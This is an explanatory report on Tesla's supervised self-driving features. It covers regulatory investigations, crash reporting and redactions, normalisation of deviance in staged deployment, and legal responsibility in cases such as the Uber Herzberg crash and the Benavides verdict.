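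In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened another case, on glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras FSD relies on. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and extended it to 3,203,754 cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that investigators have yet to analyse. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the car warned the driver that its cameras were impaired only immediately before impact or not at all.

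The day after reporting the fatal crash, Tesla began work on a better way to detect impaired cameras. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Dust or low sun can impair the driver's view as well as the cameras', so both tend to fail together. The driver may also not know that the software can no longer detect the car ahead.

These complaints are few relative to the billions of miles driven, but their number is a poor guide to how often FSD makes mistakes, because most owners who catch one never write to a federal agency. A complaint also doesn't prove that FSD was at fault.

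### Crash reports with the details removed

Under the Standing General Order, Tesla must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 feature was on within 30 seconds of impact. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of such crashes, which it says are confidential business information.

On 22 August 2026, a Tesla Model Y in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed a grass median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. Police described the crash as a driver losing control, and news reports did not mention automation. But Tesla's report to NHTSA lists its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). An article published a month earlier in the same series, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026), matched another redacted report to a crash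 that killed an 82-year-old in New Jersey. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that the investigation had identified three more such crashes.

A driver-assistance system can be on during a crash without having caused it. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without details like these, critics may blame the software for a driver's mistake, and Tesla can't show the public that its software wasn't at fault.

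At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 66 deaths over the six billion miles that Tesla's customers had driven with FSD by October 2025. The redactions prevent a comparison with the number of deaths in crashes involving FSD, because the public reports don't reliably separate FSD from Autopilot. Even if they did, some crashes might be missing. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had kept it from consistently identifying all FSD crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Electrek reports that by March 2026 NHTSA was also investigating gaps in Tesla's crash reporting.

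### Watch the driver, limit the roads or remove the supervisor

Stricter monitoring is meant to reduce the share of mistakes that drivers miss, and there is plenty of room for improvement. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and judged 11 poor, two marginal and only one acceptable. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is a much stricter check than a sensor that detects a hand on the wheel. NHTSA's comparison suggests another inexpensive improvement: letting drivers steer a little without switching the system off, so that they stay involved. But a camera can't detect whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it, as the Volvo experiment showed, and no warning helps if the car makes a sudden mistake that leaves no time to react.

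Limiting where a feature works reduces the number of mistakes it makes, which helps even if the driver is daydreaming. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, operates only on roads that the company has mapped. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across a rural highway in Virginia. Autopilot would not have been on if Tesla had restricted it to roads without cross traffic. NHTSA could require such limits, according to Transport Topics. But drivers would get less use from the feature, and engineers would get less data from the difficult roads where the software most needs to improve. Attention also fades most easily on long, empty freeways, so limits on location work best together with driver monitoring.

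In 2012 and 2013, Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways. It told them to watch the road at all times and warned them that cameras would record them. The recordings showed people using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping at freeway speed. Ordinary customers would probably have done no better, since these volunteers worked for the company and knew it was filming them. Google stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over and set out to build a car that needed no driver.

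That choice spared the public the period when the software works well enough for drivers to trust it but still needs supervision, though trained employees kept supervising the test cars. It also left Google for years without a product to sell to private owners or data from millions of customers. A company that wants those sales and that data could introduce supervised automation in stages, starting on the easiest roads with strict monitoring. It could publish mileage and crashes with the feature on and off, and open harder roads only if cars using the feature crash less than the same cars without it. Tesla has instead let owners use FSD on almost any road while regulators are still asking for the mileage data they need to judge it.

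## Whether incremental deployment makes avoidable risk seem normal

Staged release works only if the people in charge still recognise a bad result. Critics fear that they gradually stop doing so, because each step that ends without a disaster makes the next look safe, and faults that would once have halted the programme become part of ordinary operation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, an idea she developed while studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

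### What Vaughan found at NASA

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. The O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff. Vaughan first thought managers had knowingly broken the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When she read the records, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had followed it consistently.

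NASA had known about O-ring damage for years. Its engineers could inspect the seals only after a flight, so they found damage, fixed what they thought had caused it, and flew again. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced the engineers that the fix had worked. They dismissed some of the worst cases as freak events. Eventually damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. They also judged each new case against what they had accepted the time before, so the limit on acceptable damage rose a long way without anyone deciding to raise it that far.

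The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger. By the reasoning that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless miles, 24 successes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of disaster as high as 12% per launch. NASA made the same mistake with Columbia, which it lost in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank hit a wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003).

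A case of avoidable risk coming to seem normal in self-driving would have to meet four conditions: a company or regulator has a safety limit, learns that cars are exceeding it, lets them continue mainly because nothing terrible has happened yet, and then judges the next departure against the behaviour it has just accepted. This excludes a company that deliberately breaks a traffic law from the first day, and one that relaxes a limit because a good test showed it was unnecessary.

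People who apply Vaughan's idea to self-driving cars often run four claims together:

- companies relax their own limits after uneventful miles;
- drivers stop supervising;
- regulators get used to fixing faults after release;
- the public comes to accept a new kind of crash, as it accepted the old kind.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

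### Why uneventful trips teach the wrong lesson

*Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* (Lambert, 2026) describes a video of Larry, a 98-year-old from New Mexico who uses FSD to get around town and has stopped checking junctions. "It hasn't made mistakes, and I take a chance that it won't," he says. Suppose the software has one serious failure in every 100,000 trips. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n trips is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, so an owner who makes 1,000 trips a year has about a 1% chance of seeing one in that year.

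| Time with the car | Trips | Owners who have ever seen a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 years | 5,000 | 5 in 100 |
| 10 years | 10,000 | about 10 in 100 |
| 50 years | 50,000 | 39 in 100 |

After five years, 95 in 100 owners would truthfully report that their car had never made a serious mistake. Yet if all 1.74 million paying FSD users drove with it as much as these owners, there would be about 48 serious failures a day.

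A car like this would also be dangerous without supervision. At ten miles a trip, it would fail once every million miles. If every unsupervised failure led to a serious crash, the car would have about five times as many serious crashes per mile as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison.

Owners can't tell from experience alone whether they have this car or a far better one. Suppose an owner thinks it equally likely that the car fails once in 100,000 trips or once in ten million. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the probability that it is the better car should rise from 50% to 50.2%. After 5,000 trips, or about five years of driving, it should be 51.2%, but most people would feel much surer than that.

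The company has no such excuse, because it can see every trip the fleet makes. It can learn the failure rate within days if it looks for failures and not only crashes.

### Whether companies relax their limits

In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of owners a test version of its Full Self-Driving software that could roll through stop signs. Owners had to switch the function on, and it let the car cross all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). It worked only if no road at the junction had a limit above 30 miles an hour, visibility was good, and the software detected no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. After meeting NHTSA about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022, Tesla decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars and disable it through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes, and Musk wrote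 that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reports.

The rolling stop is a poor example of a company growing used to risk, although critics might cite it first. Tesla designed the software to break the law from the start, so the company had not relaxed a limit of its own. Human drivers had normalised rolling stops, if anyone had, and Tesla's conditions were probably stricter than most people's habits. But a full stop mainly protects pedestrians the driver hasn't noticed, and the software could not stop fully for a pedestrian it had failed to detect.

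A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD because they could still cross junctions without fully stopping and did not always obey speed limits (Fortune, 2023). In October 2025 it released a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Tesla had tested a mode of that name in 2018 and dropped it after a public outcry (Jalopnik, *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*). Within a day of the new release, Electrek reported that cars were rolling through stop signs and driving more than 15 miles an hour over the limit. Tesla reposted a message praising how the mode weaved "through traffic at an incredible pace" (Shepardson, 2025, *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*).

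This is closer to what Vaughan described, because Tesla had given up the mode and the rolling stops under pressure, and both came back. It still isn't a clear case, because Tesla may simply have wanted a faster car and judged that fewer people would object.

The best candidate for an example is Tesla's checks on drivers, which the company tightened in the Autopilot recall of December 2023 and later loosened. In August 2025 it announced that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention", a phrase that Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, quoted in a letter to the company. In September an independent hacker found new messages in the car's software, including "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Recommends Sleepy Drivers Try FSD* (2025). Topka objected that Tesla would be recommending FSD to people who might be unable to supervise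 it.

In November 2025, Musk told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable with letting people text at the wheel, but would first look closely at its safety statistics. On 4 December, a user asked whether the latest version allowed texting, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025), from the Tesla news site Teslarati, reports that its testers could use a phone without any prompt in light traffic, though the car still told them to watch the road in heavy congestion. Texting while driving is illegal in almost every state, and Tesla's Model Y manual forbids using handheld devices with its Autopilot features.

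Tesla had a limit, knew that drivers wanted to exceed it, and relaxed it while pointing to a good record. That record came from drivers whom the car had been prompting to watch the road, so it is weak evidence about drivers who are texting, just as launches in warm weather could not show that the O-rings would seal at 36°F. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at IIHS, told Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments no longer apply once the driver's role has changed. Tesla's reasoning is not public. Vaughan could read NASA's files in the National Archives, but nobody outside Tesla knows whether it tested the looser checks before releasing them.

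The newest allegation concerns cars with no supervising driver. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and on 9 October it opened a review to decide whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as supporting evidence, an estimated 1,000 cars and no crashes. The videos can show at most that some cars speed. It would suggest normalisation if Tesla's engineers had known about the fault and left it alone because no child had been hurt.

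### Whether drivers stop supervising

Some Tesla owners now post videos of themselves misusing the car's self-driving software. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of people sleeping, watching live television and working on a laptop while the car drives. One man plays a video game with a controller and boasts that he "beat the eye tracking camera". Another driver has hung a $20 bill over the camera. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026.

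Forty-three videos are very weak evidence of how 1.74 million users behave. People post what gets attention, and some may have staged the scene. The clips still show that Tesla's monitoring can fail to stop even blatant misuse. The month-long studies of automation complacency are far better evidence that ordinary drivers pay less attention over time, because researchers chose the drivers and filmed all of them.

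The videos also show a change in attitude. A driver whose attention drifts usually knows that it shouldn't, but one who films himself asleep and adds a caption expects approval, and sometimes gets it from Tesla's chief executive. Musk shared the clip of Larry with a heart emoji, and it passed nine million views. More than two years earlier, NHTSA had warned Tesla about seven social media posts that showed disengaged drivers. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA Warned Tesla Months Before Self-Driving Probe* describes that warning.

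Tesla has also promoted FSD to very old drivers. In March 2026 it reposted a video of an 87-year-old trying the software and wrote that FSD "can give you back your freedom". In July it posted one of Lois, a 93-year-old in San Diego who drives to see her grandchildren. As Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Tesla's support page still requires an attentive person at the wheel. University of Iowa researchers found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals, possibly because of weaker sight or slower reactions. NHTSA is investigating FSD for running red lights.

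Whether the promotion does harm depends on what these people would otherwise do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elderly driver alone would crash four times per million miles. With FSD, the car would make ten dangerous mistakes over the same distance, and the driver would fail to catch three of them, causing three crashes. FSD would then prevent one crash per million miles if the person would have kept driving, but add three if they had given up driving. Tesla's promise to give people back their freedom seems aimed at those who had given it up. That freedom is valuable to them, but the additional crashes would also endanger pedestrians.

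### Whether regulators get used to repairs after release

Critics worry that a software update has become the routine answer to every fault. The cases below are the prominent ones from 2022 to 2026 and do not include every recall.

| Fault | What happened until the repair was ready |
|---|---|
| Tesla: rolling stops, 2022 | Cars kept the feature |
| Tesla: junctions and speed limits, 2023 | Cars kept the feature |
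| Tesla: weak checks on Autopilot drivers, 2023 | Cars kept the feature |
| Tesla: collisions while moving by phone app, closed 2026 | Cars kept the feature |
| Waymo: stopped school buses, 2025 | Cars kept driving |
| Waymo: police hand signals, 2026 | Cars kept driving |
| Waymo: flooded roads, 2026 | Waymo restricted where cars drove |
| Waymo: freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
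| Waymo: closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Cars left the freeways, in California by order |

In six of these nine cases, the public remained exposed to a known fault while engineers worked on it. The three exceptions all involved driverless cars and a danger limited to types of road or weather that the company could avoid.

That pattern alone doesn't show that regulators have lowered their standards. NHTSA has always dealt with defects after release, and people keep driving ordinary cars while they wait for a recall repair. To show normalisation, a critic would need to find NHTSA treating the same behaviour more leniently than before.

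There is some evidence that incremental deployment makes avoidable risk seem normal. In 2022, the decision to remove rolling stops came ten days after NHTSA's first January meeting with Tesla, although nobody had crashed. By contrast, NHTSA's case on FSD cars running red lights already involved 14 crashes when it opened in October 2025. The agency extended the deadline for part of Tesla's answer from 19 January to 13 April 2026 (NHTSA, 2026), and the case was still open in June. NHTSA kept its investigation of FSD in poor visibility at the preliminary stage for 17 months.

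The comparison isn't quite fair to NHTSA. Tesla could switch off the rolling stop because the company had written it as a separate function. A tendency to misjudge red lights can't be removed that way, and investigators first have to establish how often it happens and why. The agency has also gone back to check whether the Autopilot and school-bus repairs worked, so it hasn't stopped caring about these risks.

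NHTSA's tolerance of risk looks reasonable in one closed case. Tesla owners can use a phone app to call their car across a car park, and some of these cars had clipped parked vehicles or failed to detect a barrier. NHTSA ended its investigation in April 2026, after Tesla had sent out six updates to improve the detection of blocked cameras. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that the agency noted only a tiny fraction of sessions had led to an incident and judged the risk low. The agency has not been able to publish a similar comparison of incidents with use for FSD on public roads.

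The lack of mileage data resembles another part of Vaughan's account, structural secrecy. Senior NASA officials knew about the O-ring problem but depended on project engineers to tell them how serious it was. An independent safety panel inspected too rarely to help. NHTSA likewise depends on companies for mileage, video and crash details. According to Senator Markey's office, the senators who challenged Tesla's safety figures also asked whether the agency had ever evaluated those figures independently. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that in September Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked which findings about inattentive drivers would trigger a recall. If NHTSA answered in writing, anyone could later check whether it had changed its threshold for a recall.

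### Whether the public has come to accept the crashes

Americans' fear of self-driving cars has not fallen steadily as the cars have spread, though it should have if exposure made people accept them whatever happened. In surveys by AAA, the motoring organisation, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, after the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. In later surveys, which aren't strictly comparable, it rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025.

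People evidently react to bad news, and fear of self-driving cars was still above its 2022 level after two years of decline. But AAA asks only about riding in the cars, so its surveys are indirect evidence about which crashes people will tolerate.

The public may not know what risk it would be accepting with supervised cars. Tesla reported 236 crashes involving driver assistance in July 2026, a monthly record. Four were fatal, and *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found that the public had never connected any of them with Autopilot or FSD. The software may not have caused these crashes, and the record count may partly reflect a record number of users. But people can't get used to a kind of crash they haven't heard of, so ignorance explains the lack of outrage at least as well as acceptance does.

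### What defenders of staged release reply

Supporters correctly answer that society normalised road deaths long ago. When 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of 2026, the government announced it as a decline. If a driverless car prevents some of those deaths, rejecting it for fear of normalising risk would preserve a far worse risk that people already accept. This argument does not apply to a feature that has not been shown to reduce deaths. It also partly supports the critics, because it shows how thoroughly people can stop noticing deaths that cheap measures would prevent.

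Another reply is that automated cars get more scrutiny than human drivers. This is true of Waymo, whose incidents in closed lanes led to recalls and a state ban from freeways even though nobody was injured. A person who drives into roadworks and hits nobody is rarely the subject of a federal report. The reply is much less true of supervised Teslas, since four deaths in one month drew almost no attention.

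Regulators have also withdrawn permission. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general acceptance of avoidable risk. But an owner needs no permit to use a Level 2 feature, so a state has nothing comparable to suspend when drivers fail to supervise it. The safeguards against normalisation are therefore stronger for driverless cars, which have better evidence of safety, than for cars with Level 2 features.

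### Telling normalisation from justified trust

People should worry less about a machine as it proves reliable, as they have with lifts that run without operators. When a company loosens a limit on its self-driving cars, outsiders can't tell from a low crash count alone whether it has earned the right to do so or has become careless, but other evidence can distinguish the two.

| | Justified trust | Normalisation |
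|---|---|---|
| Reason for loosening a limit | Results met a condition that someone wrote down beforehand | Earlier departures caused no disaster |
| Source of the evidence | Trials under the looser limit | Driving under the stricter limit |
| Minor failures | Become rarer per mile | Stay as common but cause less alarm |
| Standard of comparison | The original limit | Whatever the company accepted last time |
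| Response to a bad result | The company tightens the limit again | The company calls the result a one-off |

By these tests, Waymo's record is mixed. Its injury rate has stayed low as its mileage has grown, and the company has pulled back after failures. But it also called its repeated freeway incidents "largely isolated", which is how NASA's engineers described some of their warnings. Tesla's relaxed phone checks fail the test on the source of the evidence, unless the company has a trial that it hasn't published.

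Tesla's newest claim is too imprecise to be relevant here. In November 2026 the company said that version 15 of FSD needs 25 times fewer critical interventions by drivers, but it did not say what it was comparing with, as Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. The claim would fit an improvement from one intervention every 1,000 miles to one every 25,000, or from one every 40,000 miles to one every million. Human drivers have a police-recorded crash about every 530,000 miles. If every missed intervention meant a crash, an unsupervised car would crash about 21 times as often as a human driver in the first case and about half as often in the second.

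Intervention counts are also an unreliable measure of the software. Drivers who have stopped watching intervene less, so the count would fall even if the software had not improved. Tesla could avoid this problem by having people review a random sample of video from its cars and count the dangerous mistakes, including those no driver noticed.

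## Who is held responsible when the driver only supervises

When a supervised car kills someone, investigators often find that the driver wasn't watching the road. Critics say this makes it easy to blame the driver for a failure the company could have foreseen. Defenders answer that the driver agreed to watch. The dispute affects staged release because a company that pays for few of the crashes its product causes has less reason to wait until the product is safe.

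### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how a person can protect a machine in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure. This happens when the person is formally responsible, has little practical control, and is the easiest to blame.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. News reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. She doesn't deny those mistakes but objects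 to leaving out the people who designed the cockpit, trained the crew and had yet to replace sensors with a known fault.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned. By the time newspapers reported the overdoses, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes.

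Public blame is different from legal responsibility. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person or company committed an offence. In a civil case, injured people seek compensation, and a court can divide the fault between several parties. Regulators can order a recall or suspend a permit without a criminal conviction. The same crash can therefore lead to a criminal conviction for the driver, a large damages award against the company and no action by the regulator.

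### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo SUV fitted with the company's experimental driving software, was on its second lap of a route in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber operator, sat at the wheel to supervise. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the car's data on the collision that followed.

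| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software classed her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
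| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had added the one-second pause to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and the system did not warn Vasquez when the pause began. If the braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

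The car was about 50 metres from Herzberg when the software first classified her as a bicycle. At the recorded speed, braking from that moment within Uber's own limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's modifications switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies thought the systems were incompatible because their radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system on and its sensors working perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

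Vasquez had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the car, but its records showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show. Tempe police identified it as *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

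Uber had made such inattention more likely. It had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times with the software on, had never been reprimanded, and had won a performance award a few months earlier. The investigators found that Uber had no adequate way to assess risks and lacked staff with a background in safety management.

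The agency named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

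Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver, Vasquez, were possible. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

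Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests. But no one at the company was prosecuted for removing the second operator, or for relying on Vasquez to brake in emergencies without alerting her to them.

Elish's concept only partly fits this case. Vasquez could have braked, and watching television at work is worse than the lapses of attention that affect almost everyone who supervises a reliable machine. One can fairly hold her fully responsible for that and still blame Uber for its own decisions. The concept fits much better when a supervised car stops at a red light and then suddenly sets off, because even an attentive driver may have no time to react.

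### Two prosecutions of Tesla drivers

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The case was thought to be the first felony prosecution in the United States of someone using a widely sold partial automation system. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest and received two years of probation in 2023.

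At that time, Autopilot could not stop for traffic lights, so a driver who understood this would have known to brake. Tesla also knew that the feature couldn't handle the junctions at the end of a freeway exit, yet drivers could keep using it there. A criminal court had to decide only whether Riad had committed an offence, so his conviction doesn't show that Tesla's design was reasonable.

The Texas manslaughter case is weaker evidence of blame shifting from a machine to a person, because the driver had overridden FSD with the accelerator. The Tesla crashed into a house in Katy on 19 June 2026, and NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) puts its speed at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Prosecutors charged the driver with one count of manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy.

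A driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has yet to determine the cause, so the article overstates them when it says the agency found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash. The data show that the pedal was down, but not whether he pressed it deliberately or while unconscious.

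NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. The crashes killed about two dozen people. NHTSA can investigate the design and seek a recall, but local prosecutors decide whether to charge the driver. When someone has died, it is much easier for them to build a case against an identified driver than to prove that a distant engineering decision was a crime.

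### A jury blames both

A civil jury in Florida found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. On 25 April that year, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

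In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. Expert Institute, a litigation services company, broke down the damages as follows:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of that compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
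| Tesla's total | $242.6 million |

McGee admitted he was wrong to take his attention off the road, and had already settled with the victims separately. Tesla had refused a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla had done better in earlier cases. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. *Benavides* was the first such case with a victim outside the Tesla. A jury may find it easy to reject a claim on behalf of a driver who misused the car, but Benavides had never agreed to supervise it.

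The trial also produced evidence that regulators and the public would not otherwise have seen. An independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages.

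Tesla might pay less even if it loses on liability. Michigan Public (2025) reports that before the trial the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla says this means three times its own share, which would reduce its total payment to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say it means three times the whole $129 million, which would not reduce the $200 million in punitive damages.

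In September 2025, before Bloom's ruling, Tesla settled a separate case over the death of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado in a 2019 crash in California. The terms are confidential, so the public doesn't know how much of the blame Tesla accepted.

### Whether Tesla should have to pay for McGee's mistake

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other associations argue for reversing the verdict, saying the jury punished Tesla for offering a safety feature. The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The associations reply that none of these was standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and cause rear-end crashes.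 McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

They conclude that makers who face such verdicts will leave out new safety features. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that punitive damages are meant to punish wrongdoing and that the jury found the driver mainly responsible.

The objection to braking for obstacles beside the road is reasonable, because that feature does cause false alarms. The other two omissions are harder to defend, because General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with both a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped highways. The associations are right that these features weren't common, but Tesla could have used them.

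The associations also write that no car in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness. That may be true if he would have reached for his phone in any car. The case against Tesla is that he would have been more careful without Autopilot, because he relied on it to stop. If so, Tesla's choices helped cause his carelessness, and the verdict punishes the company for more than failing to protect him from it. The experiments on attention make this plausible in general, but they can't show what McGee would have done that evening.

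### What the product is called

The plaintiffs argued that the name Autopilot encouraged drivers to rely on the car. In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five partial automation systems, without saying who made them. For Autopilot, 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than a third for any other name.

A less suggestive name doesn't solve the problem once people have used the product. In a 2022 IIHS survey of regular users, 53% of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, the least capable of the three. Super Cruise users could take their hands off the wheel, which probably influenced them more than the name did.

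California's DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. After an administrative judge found against Tesla, the DMV ruled in December 2025 that it would suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days unless the company corrected its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. It then stopped using the word Autopilot in its California marketing, and the DMV announced in February 2026 that it would not impose the suspension.

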